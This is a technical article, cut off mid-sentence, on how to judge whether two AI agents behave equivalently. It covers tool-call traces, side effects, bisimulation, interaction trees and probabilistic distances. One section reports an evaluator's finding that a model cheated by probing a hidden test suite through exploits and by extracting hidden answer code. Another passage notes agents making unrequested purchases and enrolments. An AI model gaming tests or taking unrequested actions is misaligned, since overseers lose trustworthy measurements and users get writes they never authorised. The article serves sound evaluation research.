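# Equivalence of AI systems in their actions: comparing tool calls, side effects and logged state

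## Why equal outputs do not show equal behaviour

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if an observer cannot tell them apart by what they do. Software engineers rely on this equivalence when they replace a program and want everything that depended on it to keep working. Comparing language models that only return text is fairly simple, because there is only text to compare. An agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools in a loop, so it can send an email, charge a card or delete a file before it gives its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: researchers can inspect little except the output of a basic model, but with an agent they can also analyse the actions it executes.

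Suppose a company runs two billing assistants, A and B, and tells each to charge a customer 40 euros and email a receipt. Both reply "Done". Assistant A looked up the customer, charged the card once and sent the receipt. Assistant B looked up the customer, charged the card twice, read the payment records, refunded the second charge and sent the receipt. Either way the customer has paid 40 euros, but B's actions leave an extra charge and a refund in the payment history.

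The harness is the software around the model that passes it context, executes its tool calls and handles errors. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a charge function with a customer number and the amount 40. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets answers from, which here includes the payment service, the mail server, the customer database and the customer. Its state is what it contains at one moment, such as database rows, files and sent messages. A write is a tool call that changes state, such as charging the card, while looking up the customer is a read. An effect is any interaction between a program and its environment beyond returning a value, so reads are effects too. A side effect is an effect that changes state.

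A run is one execution of a system on one task, and its trace is the ordered sequence of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. A's trace has three calls and B's has six. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives three reasons to treat traces separately. Tool calls are discrete, typed objects, whereas ordinary model output is free text; they have observable side effects, such as sent emails; and they come in sequences, so an early divergence affects later steps. B's trace shows such an effect, since the refund was needed only because of the extra charge.

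A log is the record that a system or its operator keeps of a run, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Suppose B's first charge went through but the payment service's confirmation never arrived, and B's harness logs only calls that return successfully. The log then contains one charge and one refund, so the customer appears to have paid nothing. An effect ledger is the environment's complete record of the effects that occurred. Test environments can supply one because whoever built the test also built the payment service.

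### What the observer gets to see

An observation is whatever a comparison may see of a run. Whether A and B are equivalent depends on it:

| What the comparison sees | Assistant A | Assistant B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply | "Done" | "Done" | Yes |
| Customer's balance afterwards | 40 euros paid | 40 euros paid | Yes |
| Emails sent | One receipt | One receipt | Yes |
| Payment records afterwards | One charge | Two charges, one refund | No |
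| Trace | Three calls | Six calls | No |

The reply is the weakest evidence in the table, because a model can write "Done" whether or not it completed the task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses terms for testing agents that distinguish what an agent says from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database.

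Comparing final states is better, but we still have to choose which part of the state to compare. A and B leave the same balance but different rows behind it. A bookkeeper closing the month may reasonably care only about the balance. The customer has more reason to care about the history, because 40 euros were missing from the account while the second charge stood, and another payment could have failed as a result.

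Recent tests for agents differ on this choice, and B would score differently under each. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which is about duplicate side effects, grades agents on a ledger of committed effects as well as the final state. Its grader counts every duplicate execution, including those the agent later compensated for, and separately counts the duplicates that remain at the end. B would have one duplicate execution and no remaining duplicates. The grader also records an "overclaim" when an agent reports completion although the task failed or a duplicate remains. By that definition, B's "Done" is accurate.

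*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) would apply a stricter standard to B. Its benchmark, SABench, lists the writes the user has authorised for each task and counts any others as collateral damage. In one case, an agent cancels the meeting the user asked it to cancel, then cancels the whole recurring series. SABench uses email, calendar and ticket tools, but under the same rule B's second charge and its refund would both be unauthorised, even though the refund repaired the harm. The benchmark deliberately measures noncompliance with the authorisation, not how much damage followed. It also labels whether an unauthorised write is visible outside the workspace, as a charge on a customer's card would be.

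An observer can also detect more differences between systems by asking more questions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of a person's personality, describes a hierarchy of equivalences ordered by how many exchanges the judge may have with the system. A and B look identical after one exchange, but a second message asking how many times the assistant charged the card might reveal the difference, if B reports its own history correctly.

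### Four choices behind every claim

Anyone who claims that two systems behave alike has to specify what they observed, which environments they covered, which differences they ignored and how much disagreement they tolerated. People often specify only what they observed, and sometimes they specify none of these.

The environments matter because B may charge twice only under certain conditions. If it did so because a confirmation went missing, its trace may be identical to A's when the payment service answers promptly. If the simulated payment service in a test suite never fails, the two will appear equivalent however many times someone runs the suite. That result should be reported as "equivalent when the payment service responds", because a buyer of the software is otherwise likely to assume a much broader claim.

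Every comparison should ignore some differences. Two correct charges will have different transaction numbers and timestamps, and two good receipts may have different wording. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets out which differences count in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows. In all 507 cases, the main test compares the final contents of the backend with an expected state, field by field. The agent may retrieve information in any order, recover from a failed call or ask for extra clarification. Duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects count against it. For 30 of the cases the state is not enough, so a rubric also checks the wording of the reply, for example to confirm that it does not disclose a confidential hotel classification.

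Under those rules, B passes if a refund deletes the second charge, because it has then recovered from an error and matches the expected state. If the refund instead adds a row, as an accountant would want, B leaves extra records behind and fails.

Nobody can list in advance every difference that should count. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that some agents operating graphical interfaces put items in a shopping cart or enrolled the user in services without being asked. Scoring rubrics written before the task do not list every way it can go wrong, so the paper adds a separate pass over each trace to look for unrequested side effects. This is a good argument for counting every write as a difference unless the comparison explicitly exempts it.

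The same assistant given the same instruction twice may make different calls, so a test that required identical behaviour on every run could fail A when compared with itself. The test therefore has to accept some rate of disagreement, and that rate should depend on the effect. A different greeting on one receipt in ten would rarely matter, but a double charge in one run out of a thousand would mean about a hundred double charges a month for a company that bills 100,000 customers a month. Matching averages do not show equal behaviour either. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) points out that agents with similar success rates can differ in which tools they choose, in what order they act and in how often they repeat an operation.

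### A measurement that moves with the choice

These choices can change published numbers by a lot. The best-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs an agent on over a hundred software tasks, normally six independent times each, and fits a curve relating the probability of success to task length. The estimate therefore depends on which runs count as successes.

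In June, METR (2026) reported in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* that the OpenAI model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

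METR's standard method counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs raises the estimate to about 71 hours, but it also removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the runs as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it separately warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

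The model and the runs METR collected are the same in all three cases. If a cheating run counts as a success, the score depends only on whether the submission passed, which is like checking only the customer's balance. Counting the run as a failure takes into account how the agent got there, and this choice changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR was scoring one system against the rules of its tasks, not testing equivalence, but the same problem would affect anyone using time horizons to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol matches another model. The environments would add some uncertainty to that argument, since METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

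In November 2026 METR released an updated version of its time horizon plot. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks may help with the 16-hour ceiling, but evaluators still have to decide what to do with a run that reached the right answer by a forbidden route.

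### Equivalence and refinement

Equivalence requires that A can do whatever B can do, and vice versa. Often people want only refinement, a weaker, one-way relation in which a system does only what a specification allows. Two systems can refine the same specification and differ in everything it leaves open. If the specification is "charge the card exactly once and email one receipt", only A's run conforms. If it is "by the end of the day the customer has paid 40 euros and has a receipt", both runs conform, but A and B are still not equivalent under any observation that includes the payment records.

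Which relation to test for depends on why the systems are being compared. When a company upgrades the model inside its billing assistant, the old assistant usually serves as the reference system, whose behaviour the new one has to match. Strict two-way equivalence is a slightly odd goal here, because it would require the new model to reproduce the old one's mistakes. It is more sensible to require agreement wherever the old behaviour was right, though even this requires some specification of "right".

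Comparing scores can also mislead when a model is upgraded. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a vendor blog post, describes a test in which a newer model appeared to do much better than its predecessor. The newer model tended to add a clause to its database queries limiting the number of rows returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. This is a single anecdote, but the models did behave differently, and the scores made that difference look like a larger gain in ability than it was.

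The need for two-way equivalence is clearer when the harness changes, because the engineer who rewrites it often intends no change in what the agent does. The agent's behaviour can change anyway, even with the same model, and Anthropic reports that harness design has a substantial impact on how well agents do at long coding tasks. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) found nearly the reverse of the billing example. Its agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running a simulator of water chemistry, whose reports can reach hundreds of thousands of characters. One arrangement returned the report inline, and another left the agent to retrieve it. The researchers re-ran all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls and found that the agents computed the correct value about as often under both arrangements, but answered with it less often when they had to retrieve the report. Comparing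 only the calculations would have missed this difference, which is visible in the answers.

An investigator may want to know whether a model was distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which evaluated 18 models from 8 providers, separates behaviour that a task requires from behaviour that it leaves optional. Two billing assistants must both call the charge function to charge a card, so that shared call is not evidence of a common origin. If both also run the same unnecessary search first, that is some evidence of shared training. A company upgrading its model might not care whether the new version still runs that search, but the search could help an investigator trace the model's origins.

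Refinement is the natural relation to use when checking whether a system conforms to a specification. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to modernise old business software and generates tests from a specification of the business logic instead of directly from the old code. The paper claims no formal guarantees. It calls full formal verification intractable for most real systems and notes that practitioners use lighter methods, such as comparing the outputs of successive versions. If "outputs" means replies, this comparison will pass B.

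A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. An assistant that never charges anyone satisfies "never charge a customer twice". To rule out such an assistant, the specification has to require the charge and the receipt as well as forbid a second charge.

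## Definitions of equivalence for programs with effects

Programming language theory has several formal definitions of when two programs behave the same. Theorists first wrote them for programs that only compute a value, and later extended them to programs that write to memory, take input or choose at random, all of which an agent does. The definitions differ mainly in what an observer can see, so two programs can be equivalent under one but not another.

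### Return values, traces and bisimulation

Matache (2018) starts *Program Equivalence for Algebraic Effects via Modalities* with an intuitive definition, that two programs are equivalent if they return the same result or both run forever. By this definition, a program that computes 2 + 2 is equivalent to one that returns 4, and the billing assistants A and B are equivalent because both reply "Done". Matache points out two problems that arise even without effects. No general procedure can decide whether a program runs forever, and some programs return functions instead of numbers, so it is unclear what "the same result" means.

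Trace equivalence is stricter. Two systems are trace equivalent if they can produce the same set of traces, including the partial traces produced before a run finishes. The definition uses a set because one system may act differently from run to run. An assistant that adds up an invoice item by item is trace equivalent to one that computes the total in a single step, if both make the same calls. A and B are not trace equivalent. The order of calls also matters, even when two calls are independent and swapping them would do no harm.

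Two systems can have the same set of traces and still behave differently when they interact with people. Suppose a support agent, P, shows the customer a form with two buttons, "refund" and "escalate", and does whatever the customer chooses. Another agent, Q, shows the same form but has secretly picked one button beforehand, and only that button works. If the customer presses the other one, nothing happens and the trace gains no entry.

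Process algebra is a notation for systems that interact, in which a dot means "and then" and a plus means "or". Let *a* stand for showing the form, *b* for the customer choosing a refund and getting it, and *c* for the customer choosing escalation and getting that. P is then a.(b + c), and Q is a.b + a.c. Both have the same four traces: the empty trace, *a*, *a* followed by *b*, and *a* followed by *c*. Yet a customer who wants a refund always gets one from P, and from Q only if Q happened to pick refunds. (If Q accepted the customer's choice and then ignored it, traces would reveal this, provided they recorded which button the customer pressed.)

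Bisimulation separates P from Q because it compares what each system can still do after every step. *Dynamic Logic with Parallel Operator for Verifying Communication Protocols* (2026) gives the intuition that an external observer cannot distinguish two bisimilar processes. Formally, a relation between processes is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates two processes and either can take an action, the other can take the same action in such a way that the relation also holds between the resulting processes. Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

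Suppose a bisimulation related P and Q. Q can show the form and reach a position where only *b* is possible. P has to match this by showing its own form, after which it can do either *b* or *c*. The bisimulation would have to relate these two positions, but only P can now do *c*. So no bisimulation relates P and Q.

This definition is *strong* bisimulation, which matches every step, including internal ones such as the reasoning a model does before it calls a tool. Weak bisimulation lets either side take any number of internal steps before and after a visible action. An agent that reasons for ten steps and then charges a card is weakly bisimilar to one that charges it straight away. Internal steps still matter if they remove options. Suppose Q makes its secret choice in a separate internal step before it shows the form. That step takes Q to a position where only one button will ever work.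 P has no such position, so Q is still not weakly bisimilar to P.

### Contextual equivalence

A context C is a program with a gap in it, and C[P] is the result of putting P in the gap. Matache defines two programs P₁ and P₂ as contextually equivalent if C[P₁] and C[P₂] have the same observable behaviour for every context C. The observable behaviour can be as simple as whether the whole program stops, because the context can check for other differences and stop or loop depending on what it finds. To separate assistants A and B, we could write a context that runs the assistant, reads the payment records, and then stops if it finds one charge and loops forever if it finds two.

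This definition describes what engineers want when they replace one component of a larger system. Under any useful equivalence, replacing a part with an equivalent part should yield an equivalent whole. Matache, following the computer scientist Andrew Pitts, calls this property compatibility. Trace equivalence can lack it. If we put P or Q into a program that always presses "refund" and waits for the money, the program always finishes with P but sometimes hangs with Q. Chappe, He and colleagues (2022) note in *Choice Trees* that trace equivalence is sometimes the relation people want, but is too coarse to support reasoning part by part.

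Contextual equivalence is hard to prove directly, because there are infinitely many contexts to check. Proving that two programs are bisimilar only requires finding one suitable relation. Theorists therefore often use bisimulation to prove contextual equivalence.

Bisimilarity can be a stricter definition than contextual equivalence, even though contextual equivalence considers every surrounding program. Simpson and Voorneveld (2019) report in *Behavioural Equivalence via Modalities for Algebraic Effects* that, in the language they study, bisimilar programs are always contextually equivalent, but for some effects, including unpredictable choice, some contextually equivalent programs are not bisimilar. Matache proves that the two definitions coincide in a related language, in which every function receives an explicit argument that specifies what should happen after it finishes. *Identity from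 the Outside* warns that anyone who treats the two as the same has to check the conditions for each formalism separately.

Bisimilarity and contextual equivalence can differ because a context can only do what its language allows. A customer who sees one run of Q cannot go back and try the other button, but an engineer who can restore Q to the moment after it displayed the form can press each button in turn and find that one does nothing. Simpson and Voorneveld argue that bisimilarity should be the primary notion, because any two programs that are not bisimilar differ in some meaningful property of their behaviour. Other theorists often treat contextual equivalence as the relation that ultimately matters. For an agent, the choice depends on whether anyone will be able to restore it to an earlier state and run it again from there.

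### Programs as trees of operations

To compare programs with effects, we need a way to describe a program without fixing what its effects do. The theory of algebraic effects, which Gordon Plotkin and John Power began in the early 2000s, does this by treating a program as a tree. Each internal node is an operation, such as reading or writing, and has one branch for each result the environment could return. Each leaf is a return value.

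Simpson and Voorneveld give the example of a program that stores a number in memory, reads it back and returns the number it read plus one. If it stores 1, its tree has a write at the root, then a read with infinitely many branches, one for each number that could come back. If the memory works, the read will return 1, so the program will return 2 and never use the other branches. The tree still includes them because it describes what the program would do with any number it read, whether or not the memory works.

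A handler gives operations their meaning by specifying how to carry out each one and what result to return. An ordinary memory handler stores the last number written and returns it on every read. In an agent, the tool calls are the operations, and the harness and the services behind it together act as the handler. A simulated payment service in a test suite is a different handler for the same tree of operations.

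Whether two programs are equal can depend on the handler. Suppose one program writes 1 and then 2, another writes only 2, and both return the same value. As trees they are different, because the first has two write nodes and the second has one. With the memory handler, both programs leave 2 in memory whatever number was there at the start, so an observer of the final state can't tell which one ran. With a handler that logs every write, the first program leaves the entries 1 and 2, and the second leaves only 2.

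| What the handler does with a write | "Write 1, then write 2" | "Write 2" | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a memory cell | Cell holds 2 | Cell holds 2 | Yes |
| Appends the value to a log | Log holds 1 and 2 | Log holds 2 | No |
| Overwrites the cell and counts writes | Cell holds 2, count is 2 | Cell holds 2, count is 1 | No |

An agent usually has tools of more than one kind. A customer's address field works like a memory cell, so writing a wrong address and then correcting it leaves the same final state as writing the correct address at the start. Outgoing email works like the log, since nobody can overwrite a message after sending it. Many databases resemble the last row of the table, because they keep a version number or a "last modified" time next to the value.

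Voorneveld (2020), in *From Equations to Distinctions*, writes the memory rule as an equation, updateₙ(updateₘ(x)) = updateₘ(x), where x is the rest of the program. Under the usual equations for memory, reading a value and ignoring it, or writing back the value just read, is also equivalent to doing nothing. Each equation is a decision to ignore something an agent might do, and can be wrong for a particular tool. If a hospital logs who opens a patient's record, even an unused read appears in the log. The equations also assume that no other program reads the cell between the two writes. In a shared database, another program might read the 1 and act on it, much as another payment could fail while assistant B's second charge stood.

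For questions to a user, Voorneveld assumes no equations. The user can remember every question the program has asked, so for any two different trees, some sequence of answers will tell them apart. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" twice is therefore different from one that asks once, even if the answers don't affect what it does. For cost, Voorneveld uses a one-way rule instead of an equation, so a program with an extra unit of cost ranks no higher than the same program without it. This suits API fees, because a replacement can be cheaper but should not be more expensive.

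### Interaction trees

Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, turned this idea into a library for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to prove a compiler correct. An interaction tree has three kinds of node:

- *Ret r* stops and returns the value r.
- *Tau t* takes a silent internal step and continues as the tree t.
- *Vis e k* performs the visible event e and passes the environment's answer to k, a function that gives the rest of the tree.

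"Interaction Trees" gives a small example of a program that reads numbers from the environment until it receives a 9, then stops. The root of its tree is a *Vis* node, whose function k leads to *Ret* if the number is 9 and back to the root otherwise. The tree is infinite because the program may never receive a 9.

The main equivalence between interaction trees is *eutt* ("equivalence up to taus"), a form of weak bisimulation. We may strip any finite number of *Tau* nodes from either tree before comparing what follows. Two *Ret* nodes match if they return equal values. Two *Vis* nodes match if their events are identical and the remaining trees match for every answer the environment could give. An endless chain of *Tau* nodes matches only another endless chain, so an agent that reasons forever is not equivalent to one that replies.

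The library also lets users compare return values by any relation they choose instead of equality. We could use this to treat two final replies as equivalent when they differ in wording but report the same result. This does not loosen the comparison of events, so two charges with different transaction descriptions would still count as different unless we first translated them into a common form.

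Xia and colleagues prove that *eutt* coincides with trace equivalence for interaction trees. This is consistent with the example of P and Q, which depends on a hidden choice, because interaction trees have none. The environment's answers determine the tree's next event, and the traces record those answers. If agents were deterministic, complete sets of traces would therefore be enough to compare them.

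Passing a tree through a handler makes more programs equal. In a variant of the two-writes example, Chappe and colleagues compare "set x to 0, then set x to y" with "set x to y". Before the memory handler is applied, the trees are not equivalent, because the first begins by writing 0 and the second begins by reading y. The handler replaces every read and write with a silent step and keeps track of the contents of memory. The first program becomes three silent steps and the second becomes two, and both end with the same memory. Since *eutt* ignores the extra silent step, the programs are now equal.

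We can therefore compare two agents before or after interpretation. If we compare them before, we learn whether they would make the same calls to any service. If we compare them after, we learn only whether they have the same result with one service, but we ignore differences that this service makes irrelevant. We can also interpret some events and leave others visible, for example by interpreting operations on an agent's private scratch files while still comparing every email.

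### Hidden choices

Agents make choices that an outside observer cannot see. Ordinary interaction trees can represent such a choice only as a visible event, so *eutt* would count the branch taken as observable. Chappe and colleagues extended interaction trees to choice trees, which add nodes for these internal choices.

The central example for choice trees is a program that chooses between printing dots forever and blocking, which means it stops and can't continue. If the choice is a visible event, the observer sees which branch the program took. If it is a hidden step, the program may take the blocked branch and hang. If the choice is delayed until one of the branches can act, the program always prints dots. Choice trees have separate nodes for the hidden step and the delayed choice. The difference matters for an agent with two payment services, one of which is down. The agent may wait forever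 if it picks a service before calling it, but the customer gets an answer if the agent uses whichever service responds.

A delayed choice between two identical branches is equivalent to no choice, and neither the order nor the grouping of the branches matters. Combined with a memory handler, these rules extend the two-writes example. Chappe and colleagues prove that a program which chooses between "set x to 0, then set x to y" and "set x to y" is equivalent to one that always just sets x to y. So an agent that makes a redundant write on some runs can be equivalent to one that never does, if only the final memory counts.

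In choice trees, a handler can also make equivalent programs inequivalent. Chappe and colleagues describe two programs that each make a hidden choice and then ask the environment for a coin flip. Both can return 0 or 2 if the answer is "false", and 1 or 3 if it is "true", but they pair these results differently. One program chooses between the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3), and the other between (0, 3) and (2, 1). The two are bisimilar because the definition treats the question and its answer as a single step. If a handler inserts an internal step before the question, a program can reach a state where it has chosen a pair but not yet asked, and the two are no longer bisimilar.

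Chappe and colleagues rule this out by restricting handlers, for instance to those that either answer an event immediately or translate it into exactly one other event. Harnesses often do more than that. A harness that pauses for human approval before each tool call creates a point between decision and action where someone could inspect a choice that was previously hidden, so two agents that were equivalent without the pause may differ once it is added.

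### Stating the observations as modalities

In the examples so far, the handler or the kind of tree has largely determined what the observer could see. Simpson and Voorneveld instead specify this explicitly in the definition, by listing the tests we may apply to a program, which they call modalities. Each modality turns a property of return values into a property of whole programs, and two programs are equivalent if they satisfy the same formulas built from the chosen modalities.

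For memory, a modality tests whether the program, started with contents s, stops with contents s′ and returns a value with a given property. "Write 1, then write 2" and "write 2" satisfy exactly the same formulas of this kind. For input and output, a modality tests whether the program performs a particular sequence of inputs and outputs before it returns. If each write is treated as an output, the test "outputs 1, then 2, and stops" is true of the first program and false of the second, so whether the two programs are equivalent depends on which modalities are used.

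Even a small change to the list of modalities can change which programs are equivalent. Hidden choices have two natural modalities, which are that the program *may* return a value with some property and that it *must* do so. Suppose one agent always returns "Done", a second either returns "Done" or hangs, and a third always hangs. With only "may", the first two are equivalent, because each can return "Done" and neither can return anything else. With only "must", the second differs from the first but is equivalent to the third, because neither the second nor the third is certain to return anything. We need both modalities to separate all three agents.

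A test suite that records only completed runs effectively checks only "may" equivalence, so it would not detect that a new version sometimes hangs.

Simpson and Voorneveld also identify two conditions on a set of modalities that guarantee equivalent programs stay equivalent when used as parts of larger programs. The standard modalities for memory, input and output, hidden choice and probability meet both conditions. A new set of observations invented for an agent has no such guarantee, so two components may give the same results on every test when run alone but behave differently once installed in a larger system.

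### Probability and distance

A model with hidden choices describes what a system might do but not how often. For probability, Simpson and Voorneveld use a modality for every threshold q. It holds when the program returns a value with the given property with a probability greater than q. Under one of Voorneveld's equations for a fair coin, a program that flips a coin, continues on heads and flips again on tails is equal to one that simply continues. The first program could flip forever, but the probability of that is zero. An agent that retries a failed read in this way is equal to one that succeeds the first time, provided the comparison ignores the number of retries.

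Probabilistic bisimulation, introduced by Kim Larsen and Arne Skou, compares systems step by step. The systems are usually modelled as labelled Markov chains, in which every position has a visible label and fixed probabilities for where the system goes next. Two positions are bisimilar if they have the same label and the same total probability of moving into each group of bisimilar positions. The probabilities must match exactly, so an assistant that double-charges one customer in 1,000 is not bisimilar to one that double-charges one in 1,001, and the definition does not measure how small the difference is.

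Researchers therefore introduced distances between behaviours, which range from 0 for bisimilar positions to 1. Two systems can run side by side with their random choices correlated in any way that leaves each system's own probabilities unchanged. The distance between them is the lowest probability, across all such correlations, that they ever show different labels.

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two people who each toss a coin until it lands on tails. One coin is fair and the other lands on tails with probability 5/8. If the tosses are paired so that they differ as rarely as possible, both coins land on tails with probability 1/2, both land on heads with probability 3/8, and only the biased coin lands on tails with probability 1/8. The comparison continues only after two heads, so the distance is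 d = 1/8 + (3/8)d, which gives d = 1/5. The distance shrinks to zero as the bias does.

A small distance is useful because it limits how much two systems can differ on any property that the associated logic can express. If two assistants are at distance 0.05, their probabilities of ever charging a card twice differ by at most five percentage points. That limit is tight enough for the wording of greetings, but much too loose for a company that cares about one double charge in a thousand.

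A tiny change in a probability can move the distance from 0 to 1. In another example from the same paper, one system shows heads forever, while the other has a probability ε of switching to tails at each step. The distance is 0 if ε is zero, but 1 if ε is even slightly larger, because the second system will then eventually switch with probability 1. Suppose a monitoring agent runs without end and has a one-in-a-million chance of making a forbidden write at each step. The probability that it has made one is about 0.005% after fifty steps and 63% after a million. The distance of 1 is correct for an agent that never stops, but it is of little use for judging one that handles a single invoice.

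*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) establishes exactly when such jumps occur. The distance between two bisimilar positions does not jump if we can run them side by side so that they end up in the same position with probability 1. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can produce a sizeable distance. The paper extends the result to positions that are not bisimilar and gives an algorithm that detects these jumps in time polynomial in the size of the chain. In one example, the positions in each of two pairs are 0.05 apart. After a slight change in the probabilities, one pair stays close while the distance between the other two positions jumps to 1.

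How to define equivalence for processes with both random choices and internal (unobservable) steps is still a research topic. *A New Branching Bisimulation for Probabilistic Processes* (2026) proposes an equivalence that ignores internal steps but separates more processes than any earlier equivalence of that kind. Agents have both random choices and internal steps, so there is no single standard definition of equivalence for them.

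### What an agent comparison has to supply

All these definitions assume a complete mathematical description of both systems. For an agent, that description includes a model of the environment. Without one, *eutt* requires two agents to match for every answer a tool could return, including answers the real service never returns. If A and B differ only when a payment confirmation goes missing, *eutt* counts them as different even if that never happens.

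Xia and colleagues discuss a way to restrict the answers, which the verified C compiler CompCert also uses. We describe the environment as a "world", a function that takes an event and returns an answer and an updated world. In a world that never supplies a 9, for example, we could prove that the program waiting for a 9 runs forever. For the billing assistants, the payment service might always confirm in one world and sometimes fail to confirm in another. A and B could be equivalent in the first world and different in the second.

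Customers are harder to model than payment services because we have no fixed probabilities for what they will ask. It is safer to treat their behaviour as an unpredictable choice and require the two agents to match each other whatever the customer does. Voorneveld gives equations for combining unpredictable choice with probability, so a model that uses probabilities elsewhere does not have to assign them to customers' behaviour.

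The framework also leaves out the language model. We can include it by treating each request to the model as a visible event, in which the harness sends text and the model's output is the response. This works well if only the harness has changed. If the old and new harnesses send identical text and respond in the same way to every possible output, they are equivalent whichever model is behind them. But if one line of the instructions is reworded, they are no longer equivalent under this definition, even if the agent takes exactly the same actions.

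To allow for a reworded prompt or a new model, we have to describe how the model responds, and we can only treat it as an unknown random source. It produces each output for a given text with some probability, which stays fixed unless someone changes the model or its settings. Someone with the model's weights can compute the probability of a particular output, but they cannot feasibly add up the probabilities of all the outputs that would lead to a double charge. They have to estimate that total from repeated runs, and the estimates will contain errors. Fatmi and colleagues warn that merging positions that look bisimilar may be dangerous when the probabilities are uncertain.

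The size of the system is also an obstacle. An agent's position includes all the text it has accumulated and the state of its environment, so it may never be in the same position twice. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of positions is not much help, because there are too many positions to list.

Limiting the length of a run makes the problem easier. Suppose that, from any shared position, the two agents can be run side by side with at most a 0.1% chance of taking different next steps. The chance that they ever diverge during a 50-step run is then at most 5%. The 0.1% is hard to justify because it must hold for every position the agents might reach, and a test suite will visit only a few of them.

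## Deciding which differences between tool calls matter

Before we can count how often two agents take different next steps, we have to decide which tool calls count as the same. Raw traces almost never match. Suppose a company asks its old billing assistant and a replacement to charge a customer for invoice 1207 and email her a receipt, and the harnesses record these calls:

| Call | Old assistant | New assistant |
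|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer, email "Ana@example.com"; returns customer 81 | get_invoice, number "1207"; returns 40 euros |
| 2 | get_invoice, number 1207; returns 40 euros | lookup_client, email "ana@example.com"; returns customer 81 |
| 3 | charge_card, customer 81, 40 euros; returns payment 5f2 | create_payment, client 81, 4000 cents; returns payment 9b7 |
| 4 | send_email to Ana: "Receipt for payment 5f2: 40 euros" | send_email to Ana: "Thanks, Ana! We received 40 euros (payment 9b7)." |

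A plain text comparison shows a difference in every row, although the assistants seem to have done the same job. We can remove the irrelevant differences by rewriting both traces in a common form, but every rewriting rule can also remove a difference that matters.

### Putting two traces into a common form

We can start by matching tools that do the same job under different names, so that charge_card and create_payment both become "charge". The names alone are weak evidence. The new tool might only reserve the money until someone confirms the payment, or it might send its own receipt, and then Ana would get two. To check, we can run both tools from the same starting state and compare everything that changes, including outgoing messages.

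Arguments also need a standard form, with one unit for money, one type for numbers and one spelling for addresses, so that 40 euros equals 4000 cents. A rule that is too general can hide real differences. Putting an email address in lower case rarely changes who gets the message, but doing so to a file path can make it point to a different file. Rounding to whole euros would make a charge of 40.49 look the same as one of 40. Filling in the default value for a missing argument is also risky, because the service may later change its default, which would affect only the assistant that left the argument out.

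The payment service generates a new number for every payment, so we replace 5f2 and 9b7 with placeholders. We need to give each generated value its own placeholder and reuse it wherever that value appears. Suppose an agent makes a correct charge and a mistaken one, then refunds one of them. If we replace every payment number with "ID", refunding the wrong charge looks the same as refunding the right one. Using "payment from the first charge" and "payment from the second charge" instead lets us tell which charge the agent refunded.

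Only values that the environment generated during the run should get placeholders. Customer 81 existed before the run, and replacing that number would hide a charge to the wrong customer. Similarly, we can ignore the time when the service recorded a charge, but not the start time of a meeting the agent booked.

Generated identifiers will probably become more common in traces. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, dropped sessions. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that keeps state between calls now issues an explicit handle, which later calls pass back as an ordinary argument. Every pair of runs will differ if we compare handles as they are, but if we blank them all out, we won't notice when an agent adds an item to the wrong shopping basket.

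Separating reads from writes lets us require the same writes and allow extra reads, which is often sensible. But a read can be the only sign that an agent had a good reason for what it wrote. One assistant might look up the amount on an invoice and charge 40 euros. Another might charge 40 euros without opening the invoice, because that figure appears in an example in its instructions. Both make the same write, but the second would also charge 40 euros for the next invoice, whatever the amount due.

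To compare free text, such as the body of the receipt, we can extract the amount and the payment number and compare those exactly, then ask a person or a language model whether the rest of the wording is acceptable. A single similarity score for the whole body would be a mistake, because "We received 40 euros" and "We received 400 euros" differ by only one character. If a text argument is a program, such as a database query or a shell command, we have to compare what it does.

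With these rules applied, the two traces contain the same four calls and differ only in the order of the two reads. Traces with deliberate faults, such as a second charge or a refund of the wrong payment, are a useful test of the rules. If a faulty trace matches a correct one, at least one rule is too broad.

### Changing the order of calls

Mazurkiewicz traces are the standard way to state which orders of actions are interchangeable. The definition starts from a set of actions and an independence relation I, which contains the pairs of actions that may swap places. The relation is symmetric, and no action is independent of itself. Two actions that are not independent are dependent.

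Monteiros de Andrade and Santos da Cruz (2026), in *Finite products in commutative monoids*, write the rule for swapping as

u a b v ≡ u b a v, whenever (a, b) is in I,

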